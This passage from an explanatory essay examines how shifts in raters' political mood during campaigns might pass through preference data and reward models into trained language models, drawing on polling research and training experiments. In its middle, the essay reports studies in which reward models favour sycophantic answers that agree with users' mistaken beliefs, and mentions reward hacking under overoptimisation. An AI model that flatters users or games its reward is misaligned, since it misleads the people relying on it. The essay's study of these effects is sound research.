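Using a hundred times as many raters barely reduces the error, while spreading the same 1,000 raters over 12 windows cuts it by more than half. A developer with data from only one window also can't detect the problem from that data. Everyone in the window shares the same u, so a margin of error calculated from the votes reflects only individual differences. The calculated standard error would be 1.6 points with 1,000 raters and 0.2 with 100,000, so the developer would become more confident in a figure that was typically still 5 points off.

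The 12 windows have to be independent. Consecutive weeks aren't, because a story that dominates the news one week is often still in the news the next. Suppose each week's period effect has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous week's, 0.64 with the week before that, and so on. Twelve consecutive weeks then give only about as much information as two independent windows, and the standard error is 3.8 instead of 2.1.

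Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who propose that strain can change what raters reward, do a similar calculation for raters who share working conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who supply preference data. But even a small correlation matters in a large group. In the example with A and B, the correlation is 0.01, and the raters in one window, however many there are, can't provide more information than about 100 independent ones.

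The formula also assumes that individual errors average out to zero, which they won't if raters' inconsistency leans in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in their two datasets.

### A shared drift in real votes

There is now good evidence that votes on AI answers move together over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. They kept only comparisons between models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. That share averaged 17.1% over the whole period.

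The standard error of this estimate was 0.07 when they allowed only for similarities among votes on the same pair of models. It rose to 0.18 when they also allowed for similarities among votes cast in the same week, roughly as if they had a seventh as many votes. Something beyond the models themselves was therefore moving each week's votes together, perhaps a news event or a change to the website.

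Chen and colleagues think the long rise occurred because people's standards went up as AI improved. The timing fits, and the rise also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, at 1.90 points a month. They identified voters by network address, though, so some "voters" may be several people. Controlling for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts made little difference. These findings don't concern politics, but they show that the date of a judgment can matter a great deal even when the models haven't changed.

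Choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Any change in that share over seven months was probably no bigger than 1.9 points in either direction. During the same months, "both are bad" verdicts became much more common, gaining roughly 14 points. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reason to expect this, because an answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. If raters become harsher about everything, both scores fall by the same amount and the gap does not change. A developer who records only which answer won should therefore be fairly safe from a general change in standards.

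A political mood is more troublesome because it can favour one answer over the other. Chen and colleagues' test probably wouldn't detect this, because the better model doesn't always give the more conservative or the more liberal answer, so a political tilt could help it on some prompts and hurt it on others. Chen and colleagues also warn that opposite changes in different pairs of models can offset each other in the overall share.

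### How a period effect enters the reward model

A period effect that favours A adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + u)))

Suppose 55% of raters would normally prefer A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between the scores. During one collection window, the news adds a period effect of 0.4, raising the gap to 0.6, and about 65% of raters pick A. A reward model has no term for the date, so its best fit to these votes is a gap of 0.6. It cannot learn from that window's data that two-thirds of the gap will disappear.

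Careless clicking, by contrast, would shrink A's lead but not reverse it. If a fifth of the raters chose at random, support for A would fall from 55% to 54%, and the reward model would learn a slightly smaller gap.

The 0.4 is invented and large, equal to ten percentage points on a close comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the effect with a smaller shift, from 50% to 53%, which changes the gap by 0.12. Nobody seems to have measured a period effect on political comparisons, so either number could be wrong. A real reward model also fits many pairs at once and may not match any of them exactly. A mood that affected one pair would probably have little effect on the model, but one that affected every answer about the border would be much easier for it to learn.

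How strongly raters feel about each pair matters too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias among raters carries over into the reward model. They study sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait that some answers have and others lack. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, whether it favours the trait depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the answer with the trait wins, across pairs in which only one answer has it. Suppose answers that lead with the economy win 55% of the votes in nine pairs but only 10% in a tenth. Their average log-odds are −0.04, so the reward model will tend to score such answers slightly lower, even though most raters preferred them in nine of the ten pairs. An event that made raters strongly reject a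 few answers could therefore affect the reward model more than one that slightly shifted their choices in many close pairs.

### What training does with the shift

Once the reward model has learned the shift, training the language model can enlarge it. In theory, the best result of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The left-hand side is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability for the starting model. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. As before, β is the weight of the penalty.

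Z(x) is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. The period effect therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(u/β). If u is 0.4 and β is 0.1, this factor is exp(4), or about 55. The table shows how this would affect a model that started out giving A and B equally often. The arrows run from training on ordinary votes to training on votes that contain the period effect.

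| β | Period effect multiplies the odds of A by | How often the model gives A if 55% of raters normally prefer it | How often the model gives A if 45% of raters normally prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 55% → 65% | 45% → 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 60% → 77% | 40% → 60% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 88% → 99.8% | 12% → 88% |

The last column is more worrying because a ten-point shift among nearly evenly split raters turns a model that usually gives B into one that usually gives A. If raters already preferred A, the odds would change just as much, but users would notice little difference.

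*RLVF* (2024), a paper on training models with written feedback, shows the same pattern for a related method. The ideal model matches the preference in its training data at β = 1 and exaggerates it at smaller values. The result also depends on how often the starting model gives each answer. If it gave A once in a thousand times, multiplying the odds by 55 would raise A's share to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is already confident in one kind of answer.

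Real training usually falls short of the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes PPO, a common training algorithm, as only an approximate way to reach the optimum. PPO updates the model in small steps, using answers the model itself produces, until the developer stops it. The formula also treats every prompt separately, but a single network with limited capacity has to answer them all. Real answers differ in accuracy, length and tone as well as politics, so a small reward for political emphasis may have little influence on which answers training favors.

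Developers also have a reason to stop training against the reward model early. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments in which the reward model's score kept rising after the answers had begun to get worse, as judged by a better standard. Stopping when quality drops also limits how far any political tilt can grow.

Some training procedures increase the effect instead. A developer can train a model, treat the result as the new starting point and train again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, doing this k times has the same effect as dividing β by k. Two rounds with the same reward model at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds in the example by about 3,000 instead of 55. In the paper's experiments, the theory correctly predicted how the reward model's scores behaved but not the true quality of the answers,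 which was much better than it would be with a smaller β.

The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score a mixture of answers to users who held a mistaken belief. For about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than those that corrected the mistake. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model with a political tilt should have a similar effect, though they didn't test one.

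### When events change who answers

The period effect in these calculations can come from a change in who takes part, even if no one changes their mind. Some of the best-known swings in election polls seem to have happened this way.

Barack Obama was widely thought to have done badly in the first debate of the 2012 American presidential campaign, and the polls then swung sharply to his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney. One pollster had Obama nine points ahead in September and tied in early October. But the share of its respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%. Either the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or fewer Obama supporters were answering the poll.

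Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, could separate changes in opinion from changes in who answered because they had surveyed many of the same people repeatedly through the Xbox gaming platform. They analysed 83,283 people who had taken part before the debate and stated their party when they joined. For two weeks after the debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to answer. After adjustment for age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support appeared to drop by six points. Adjusting also for party, ideology and past vote reduced the drop to between two and three points. Only about 0.5% of people switched from Obama to Romney.

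The Xbox sample was 93% male and mostly under 30, which makes it an odd basis for conclusions about the electorate. But figures for Obama also moved far less than those in ordinary polls in a separate panel run by the research organisation RAND, which paid people two dollars an interview and got responses from about 80% of them.

Political scientists call this differential partisan nonresponse. *Mark Palko, Doug Rivers, and Nate Silver scooped us!* (2022) quotes a 2012 passage in which Palko suggests that supporters of a candidate who is rising in the polls are happier and so more willing to respond, while the other side's supporters lose interest. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) describes the same pattern in the 2016 campaign, when Donald Trump's supporters responded more after the Republican convention and Democrats responded more after theirs.

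A larger sample doesn't help here either. If half the public supports a candidate but those supporters are a fifth less likely to respond, they make up 44% of the sample whether it contains 100 people or 100,000. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans from the 2024 election. The survey had matched its respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as sex and race, but before further weighting it still underestimated Trump's vote across the states. Chooi calculated that its 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth about 19 people chosen at random, and its 85 in Vermont about 12. These figures include respondents who didn't vote, which explains part of the error, but the underestimate remained among confirmed voters.

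Weighting the sample to match the election result removed most of that bias. Pollsters can do this because they eventually learn how the public voted. Developers can't correct their data this way because no comparable event will reveal what share of the public really prefers answer A.

Nonresponse doesn't always depend on politics, though. SSRS, a polling firm, tracked who answered the surveys it sent to its standing panel during 2024. In most of them, likely Trump voters and likely Harris voters were about equally willing to take part. That remained true around Joe Biden's debate with Trump in late June and Biden's withdrawal in July, so the firm concluded that the movement in its polls at that time was probably real. Its analysis covers only people who had already agreed to join the panel.

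A swing in participation as large as the one in 2012 would have a modest effect on preference data. Suppose 70% of Democratic raters and 30% of other raters prefer A. If Democrats fall from 47% of the team to 42%, support for A falls by two points. The Democratic share would have to change by 25 points to move support by ten points, as the period effect of 0.4 did. Training could still enlarge the effect. At β = 0.1, the two-point fall would cut the ideal model's odds of giving A by more than half.

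### Whether paid raters come and go with politics

No published data seem to show whether the people who compare AI answers work more when their party is doing well. There is reason to expect a smaller effect among paid raters than in polls, because a contractor who skips a shift loses pay, while someone who ignores a pollster loses nothing. RAND's panel, which paid its members and kept most of them, is encouraging, although payment may not be the only reason it was stable. Volunteers on a site like Chatbot Arena are unpaid, so they lack this incentive to keep rating after a bad week for their party.

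Paid pools can still change quickly when events bring in new workers. *Turking in the time of COVID* (Arechar and Rand, 2021) examined 23 studies run between February and July 2020 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. After the American government introduced social distancing that March, the share of new accounts in each study rose from 17% to 34%. The newcomers leaned more Republican than the existing workers. They were also less attentive, which might have made their stated politics unreliable, but the party difference remained among people who gave consistent answers when asked again.

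Another study found no change in the mix of workers on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. Arechar and Rand think both that result and their own can be right, because they had stopped requiring workers to have experience a few weeks before the restrictions, while most researchers still required it. A vendor that hires only experienced raters might therefore have noticed little, while one that was expanding quickly could have ended up with a different political mix within weeks.

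Events much smaller than a national emergency can also change who takes part in studies. In July 2021, a TikTok video recommended Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, as a way to earn extra money. Charalambides (2021) reported for the company in *We recently went viral on TikTok* that about 30,000 people signed up, many of them women in their twenties like the video's creator. Studies without quotas suddenly had far more young women. The company didn't report how the video affected participants' politics.

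Slower changes are easier to miss. The share of Republicans and people who leaned Republican among new recruits to Pew Research Center's main survey panel fell from 45% in 2015 to 38% in 2020 (Pew Research Center, 2021). The centre couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to reluctance to take part, since it had also changed how it recruited people.

A developer could watch for such changes by asking raters about their politics, but the timing matters. Pew Research Center has found that bogus respondents in online polls that anyone can join tend to say they voted for whoever won. If some raters do the same, a developer who first asked after an election would overcount the winner's supporters, and might see a shift in the team's politics even though the same people were still doing the work.

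## Whether a trained model keeps the opinions of its raters

In theory, a reward model can learn a mood that its raters share, and training can then amplify it. A direct test would train the same model twice, once on labels from a calm period and once on labels from a politically charged one. No published study seems to have done this, so the claim that the political calendar biases AI models through preference data is untested.

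The closest experiments vary factors such as the raters' politics or the text a model learns from, rather than the date of the labels. They suggest that preference data can change a model's political answers substantially when raters choose between answers that take opposite sides. Raters rarely face that choice in ordinary preference data, which usually changes a model's political answers much less.

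### Tests that involve a change over time

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a version of DPO for preferences that change over time, but the changes in its tests are simulated. In some tests, the preferences shift gradually from those of one country to those of another. In others, the labels come from one reward model up to a chosen point and from a different one afterwards. The later the switch came, the further ordinary training methods fell behind the new method, presumably because a late switch leaves most of the data out of date. This supports the warning in *Moral Change or Noise?* that a model trained on fixed data may not match people's later decisions. The tests can't show whether real raters change their preferences around an election.

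Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, split real data by the political calendar, but they used text instead of ratings. They further trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on news articles and Reddit posts from either before or after Donald Trump took office in January 2017. Then they measured its responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. In most comparisons, the model trained on the later text was further from the centre.

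A model can pick up some of the politics of the period its text comes from. In related tests, though, most shifts were small even when all the text came from one political side. The largest shift came from training on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Ratings also carry much less political information than text, because a rater only picks between two answers that a model has already written, while a Reddit post can contain a whole argument about immigration.

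### The same model with different raters

The closest evidence on raters' politics comes from Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. In each run, they trained two copies of one model on the same questions and the same candidate answers. One copy learned from simulated raters who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse mix. The simulated raters based their choices on how real Democrats and Republicans had answered Pew Research Center surveys.

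The researchers then tested both copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all fifteen runs, five for each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic raters' preferences gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats.

Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because two copies can end up different even if they learn from the same kind of raters. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, copies trained on separate Democratic and Republican feedback disagreed on 31.9% of questions, while copies that both learned from the general population still disagreed on 3.8%. The researchers ran each condition only once, so these figures are approximate.

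How much a model keeps its raters' opinions depends heavily on how hard the developer trains it. With lighter training, the Qwen2.5-1.5B copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%, about as often as copies trained on the same feedback in the smaller experiment. A political difference between two teams of raters could therefore almost disappear in one developer's model and be obvious in another's.

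As the number of simulated raters per question rose from 10 to 20 to 50, disagreement between the Qwen2.5-0.5B copies rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%, although neither group's views had become more extreme. More votes probably make a group's shared lean easier for the model to learn.

The effect can also spread to subjects that raters never judged. Törnberg and colleagues removed all the questions on one area, such as economic policy, from the training data and tested the copies on that area alone. Averaged over four areas, the Qwen2.5-1.5B copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the prompt's wording, and the differences were in the expected political direction. The other two models were less consistent. Mistral showed a stable political difference mainly on economic policy and welfare.

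No election changes a team of raters as much as a switch from 90% Democratic to 90% Republican. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer answer A. The mostly Democratic team then picks A 66% of the time, and the mostly Republican team picks it 34% of the time. That 32-point gap is more than three times the already large ten-point period effect in the earlier example. Törnberg and colleagues call their 90–10 split a stress test. It shows that raters' politics can carry over to a model, but it does not reliably estimate the effect of a campaign season.

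In an exploratory part of the study, the researchers trained models on an even mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each example stating the user's party. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on roughly 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 3% to 4%. If users state their politics more often after an election, as Zu's results suggest, preference data from those weeks might teach a model to tailor its answers to a user's politics. A developer who tested the model only with neutral questions could miss this.

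In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany judge a model's answers to prompts related to gender. Conservatives rated the answers as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on liberal ratings and on an equal number of conservative ratings. The copies trained on liberal ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative ratings.

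So a difference between real groups of raters can remain after training, even on a quality that isn't a policy position. But the difference was modest, and raters within each group often disagreed. Some technical choices had larger effects. For example, keeping every rater's judgment reduced toxic answers by about 53% more than training on the majority verdict. Two datasets from different years could therefore produce different models because the developer changed how it combined votes, even if the raters' politics stayed the same.

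### Which stage of training sets political values

How much raters can change a model also depends on what it has already learned. Developers usually train language models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference data usually comes after both.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed two sizes each of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 3 through the last two stages of training. They repeatedly paused training to ask the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Another AI model judged whether each response was for, against or neutral on the topic.

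Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' stances, and the direction depended on the example answers. After training on WildChat conversations, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of AI-written examples, the neutral share barely changed and the supportive share rose by 15 points. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold political views.

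Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal to none, which slightly understates it. On climate change, supportive responses rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. Most of the other changes they list are around 10 points or smaller.

They suspected that the datasets gave the models little to learn from, because the chosen and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in style or tone. To test this, they created 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supportive answer was always labeled as the chosen one. The table compares the effects of this artificial data and an ordinary dataset on the smaller Llama model.

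| Training method | Change in supportive responses on immigration, ordinary data | Change when the supportive answer always wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | +11 points | 0 points |
| DPO | +2 points | +53 points |
| SimPO | +18 points | +15 points |

Only DPO responded strongly to the artificial data. When the opposing answer always won, DPO moved the model partway toward opposition, but not far enough to make that the model's main stance. PPO hardly moved the model in either case, probably because of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes, as the amplification formula predicts. PPO and SimPO moved the model at least as much with ordinary data as with the artificial data, so some of the movement on ordinary data may have little to do with which political side won.

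These results help explain why Törnberg and colleagues found larger effects. Their simulated raters chose between survey answers that took different positions, so each choice carried a clear political signal. Immigration answers A and B from the opening example are more like ordinary preference data because they differ only in emphasis. A test that sorts responses into support, neutral and oppose might label both neutral, and would fail to detect that a model had learned to discuss the border first.

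A model may also acquire its political leanings before either of these stages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the training data of three open models. The researchers could follow every stage from web text to preference data for OLMo 2, the most fully documented of the three. An AI model classified samples of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

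| OLMo 2 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main pre-training text | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning examples | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| Preference data | 1.8% | 0.29% |

Only about 2% of the preference data was political. Even if an election changed how raters judged every political answer, the other 98% of the data would be unaffected, unless the change spread to other subjects. The classifier missed about a third of the left- and right-leaning articles in a validation test, so the true political share may be somewhat higher.

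Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the data with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as immigration and welfare. They scored the data on each issue as

Stance = (S − O)/(S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. A score of 1 means that all the documents with a position support the policy, and −1 means that they all oppose it. The models' stances came from their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites.

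The two sets of stances had an average correlation of 0.87. For OLMo 2, the correlation was already 0.88 between the main pre-training text and the model before any fine-tuning, and it was 0.93 between the preference data and the model trained on it. The leanings therefore seem to have appeared early and lasted. But the stances in the datasets are very similar, so a correlation can't show which dataset caused the model's views. The correlation is also a rough measure because it covers only eight issues. The pre-training text leaned against open foreign policy while the models leaned in favour of it, perhaps because the statements were mostly about the European Union and the documents were mostly about wars and American policy.

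The evidence on training stages is mixed. Earlier research found that models leaned further left after fine-tuning than before it, which suggested that human feedback might be responsible. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had three public reward models, all trained on standard preference data, score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

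A second experiment made raters' politics a less convincing explanation for the lean. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, on material such as science questions and everyday facts, and removed the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 cases, the resulting models still scored left-leaning statements higher. The lean varied by topic, with both kinds of reward model favouring the left on renewable energy and the right on taxation. The researchers found that features of writing style mostly didn't explain the lean.

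A reward model's biases likely come partly from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten public reward models built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They looked at which words scored highest as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to build a reward model on each family. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

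Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference persisted. They studied broad values rather than left-right politics, so their work doesn't fully explain what Fulay and colleagues found. But it does mean that a reward model's political lean is weak evidence about its raters, and that two companies could buy the same ratings in the same month and still get different reward models.

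### Whether narrow or neutral data can carry politics

Even if political material makes up little of the preference data, a shift in how raters judge it will matter more if models generalise from it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, show how far models can generalise. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose. The answers came in right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions. No version mentioned parties or politicians, and all passed OpenAI's checks on training data.

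They then asked the trained models about unrelated subjects, from criminal justice to holiday plans, and had an AI model score each response on a political scale from 0 to 1. Across ten of these subjects, training on the right-leaning answers moved the average score 0.186 to the right, and training on the left-leaning answers moved it 0.168 to the left. Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right, but by less. GPT-4.1 may have started further left than the balanced data, in which case even neutral material would move it to the right. A developer who compared a model only before and after training could mistake such a shift for bias in the new data.

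Training on 50 polished answers to human resources questions had a similar effect, moving the model left by 0.152. The answers tended to explain individual problems in structural terms. Models also moved right when trained on a preference for country music, and left when trained on a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. Gemma 3 moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left after the same economics training. On an outside test based on American opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's partisan score changed only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.01 with the right-leaning data and to 0.07 with the left-leaning data. Mixing in an equal amount of general training data also weakened the effect. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift, and the right-trained model kept a clear shift on only two of ten subjects.

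Graham and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not preference labels, and the answers in each slanted dataset consistently leaned one way. Raters in an election season would provide a much weaker and less consistent signal. The result may be more relevant to people who write example answers for fine-tuning. If a campaign affects what they write, it would influence the model at the stage that Bhatia and colleagues found most powerful.

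Data with political associations does not always push a model in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies moved well away from the original model's political answers, but they usually gave answers similar to each other's, with no clear lean to either side. Because the training changed the answers whichever teams it favoured, researchers need to compare the two trained copies with each other, not just with the original, to find the effect of the labels.

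One small exploratory experiment used real preference data from PRISM participants in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. The researchers took roughly 600 pairs of answers per country from everyday conversations, leaving out conversations meant to cover values or controversial subjects. They used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for each country, then gave all four an international set of opinion questions.

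No copy reliably matched its own country's opinions better than those of the other countries. All four were closest to American and British opinion, as the original model may already have been. Their styles differed slightly, with more colons from the American copy and more question marks from the British one. But a statistical test for telling those two apart by style was right only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

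This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that raters' choices about everyday answers don't reflect much of their national politics. But the experiment was too small to settle the question. A model of that size, trained on a few hundred pairs, may not have learned enough from its raters to show an effect, and differences in the quality of training could hide a small one. Differences between countries also aren't the same as a change of mood within one country.

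### Models during the 2024 election

Another approach is to watch commercial models during a campaign. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the American presidential election and asked each in 22 ways, for example after the statement "I am a Democrat" or with a request for a short answer. Eight of the models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the latest news.

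To compare so many answers, the researchers converted each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer that the same model gave to the same question over the whole period:

Distance = 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u stands for the day's answer and v for the average. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. A lasting jump in the distance means a model has started to answer differently, but it doesn't show whether the new answers are further left, further right or just worded differently.

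Cen and colleagues found gradual drift and abrupt shifts. Among the models without internet access, the clearest jumps came on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October jump appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's switch from the May version to the August one. The researchers couldn't explain the two September jumps. They suggest that developers may have caused some changes by adjusting their systems in response to events such as debates or scandals, but they have no direct evidence of this.

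Most of the changes were mild. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would view Kamala Harris favourably and added that this "still reflects a net unfavorable rating". A day later, it referred instead to "the challenges she faces in public perception". On another question, it started to mention that lower-income voters may lean Democratic. Answers also fluctuated from day to day for no known reason, even though the researchers had chosen the setting that should make a model give the same answer each time.

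New preference data probably didn't cause the September changes in Claude. The researchers requested a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated 20 June 2024, so Anthropic should not have retrained it. The jump on 3 September also appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies probably didn't both retrain their models on new ratings that day. The study's queries to Perplexity also switched to a different model version around that date. A change in the study's own software might explain all of this, though Cen and colleagues don't propose it.

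Researchers can't isolate the effect of preference data even in the October update to GPT-4o. OpenAI may have changed the example answers, the safety training and the ratings all at once, and it hasn't said when raters labeled the data for either version. A developer also needs time to collect ratings and train on them, so a model that people use in October normally reflects judgments from earlier months. If campaign-season ratings affect models, the effect might not appear until the following year, after this study had ended. Researchers can track when a model's answers change during an election, but they would need the developer's records to find out why.

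### The missing experiment

A proper test would vary only the date of the labels. Researchers would choose a set of prompts and write two answers to each. Some pairs should take opposite sides on an issue, some should differ only in emphasis, like A and B, and others should have nothing to do with politics, such as answers about fixing a bicycle. If judgments of the bicycle answers changed as much between dates as judgments of the immigration answers, politics would be an unlikely explanation.

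Raters would then judge the same pairs, under the same instructions, in a calm period and again during a campaign. Ideally, some raters would take part both times, and others would be new recruits matched to the first team on party, past vote, age, education and rating experience, in case the returning raters remembered their earlier choices. The researchers should record everyone's politics well before the election.

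Part of this design has a precedent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had paid workers compare summaries written by different models. The researchers were concerned about "labeler drift", so they included comparisons between the same two sources, an early version of their model and a set of reference summaries, in most batches. The share of workers who preferred one source stayed about constant. That is encouraging for ordinary rating work, but the researchers weren't looking for political changes, and a stable average could hide a shift on a few political subjects.

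Smaller shifts take more judgments to detect. If raters split roughly evenly and every vote is independent, each period needs about 400 votes for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point shift, and about 4,400 for a three-point shift. Several votes from one rater count for less than the same number from different people, so the real totals would be higher. Asking the same people in both periods would reduce the number needed.

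One calm period and one campaign wouldn't be enough, however many people took part, because any two periods can differ for reasons unrelated to an election. The researchers could collect labels in several calm periods to see how much judgments normally vary. They could also run the same task in a country with no election at the time and subtract its change:

Election effect = (campaign − calm, country with an election) − (campaign − calm, country without one)

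If support for answer A rises from 50% to 58% in the country with an election and from 50% to 53% in the other, the estimated effect of the election is five percentage points. This assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the election. Repeating the study at several elections would make the estimate depend less on that assumption.

In the training stage, the researchers would start every copy from the same supervised fine-tuned model and change only the labels. They should train several copies on each set of labels, because two copies can differ by chance. Training more copies on two random halves of the calm labels would measure those chance differences. The results of Bhatia and colleagues are a good reason to use both DPO and PPO, and those of Törnberg and colleagues are a good reason to try both light and heavy training.

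The researchers would then ask new questions of the copies trained on ratings from calm periods and those trained on ratings from campaigns, comparing which side each answer takes and which considerations it puts first. If the raters' choices had changed but the two sets of copies differed no more than chance would explain, training would have diluted the effect. If the copies differed in the same direction as the raters, training would have passed a temporary political shift on to the model.

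Small open models would be good enough for a first attempt, so the main difficulty is timing. To study the 2028 American presidential election, researchers would need to collect their calm-period labels in 2027, before the campaign dominates the news.

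## Telling lasting change from a passing shift

When raters' judgments shift during a campaign, a developer should trust the newer ones if the change will last and otherwise the older ones. One method from AI research gives judgments less weight as they get older, which does harm if the change is temporary.

### A discount applied to immigration polls

In this example, the share of Americans who told Gallup they want less immigration stands in for the share of raters who prefer answer B, which starts with pressure on the border. Gallup's figure was 31% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 41% in 2023 and 55% in 2024. In 2024, a developer uses these four figures to estimate the share for 2025, when people will be using the model.

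A plain average gives 41.3%. Halving the weight for each year of age gives a higher figure:

(55 × 1 + 41 × 0.5 + 38 × 0.25 + 31 × 0.125)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 47.4%

| Method | Estimate for 2025 | Error, given that opinion fell to 30% | Error if opinion had stayed at 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 41.3% | 11 points too high | 14 points too low |
| Half the weight for each year of age | 47.4% | 17 points too high | 8 points too low |
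| Latest poll only | 55% | 25 points too high | None |

Discounting did worse than the plain average because opinion fell back, which made the oldest of the four polls the best predictor. If opinion had stayed at 55%, discounting would have done better. It was impossible to tell from the data available in 2024 which would happen, and a straight line through the four polls wrongly predicts a rise to 60% in 2025.

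The drop lasted, with 29% wanting less immigration in 2026. A prediction based only on the latest poll would have been off by 25 points for 2025 but only one point for 2026, so the same rule can go from the worst choice to the best from one year to the next.

### How non-stationary DPO works

*Right Now, Wrong Then* builds this kind of discount into DPO. Researchers describe preferences that change over time as non-stationary, so the method's name is non-stationary DPO. It starts by adding the date to the Bradley-Terry formula:

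P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A,t − r_B,t)))

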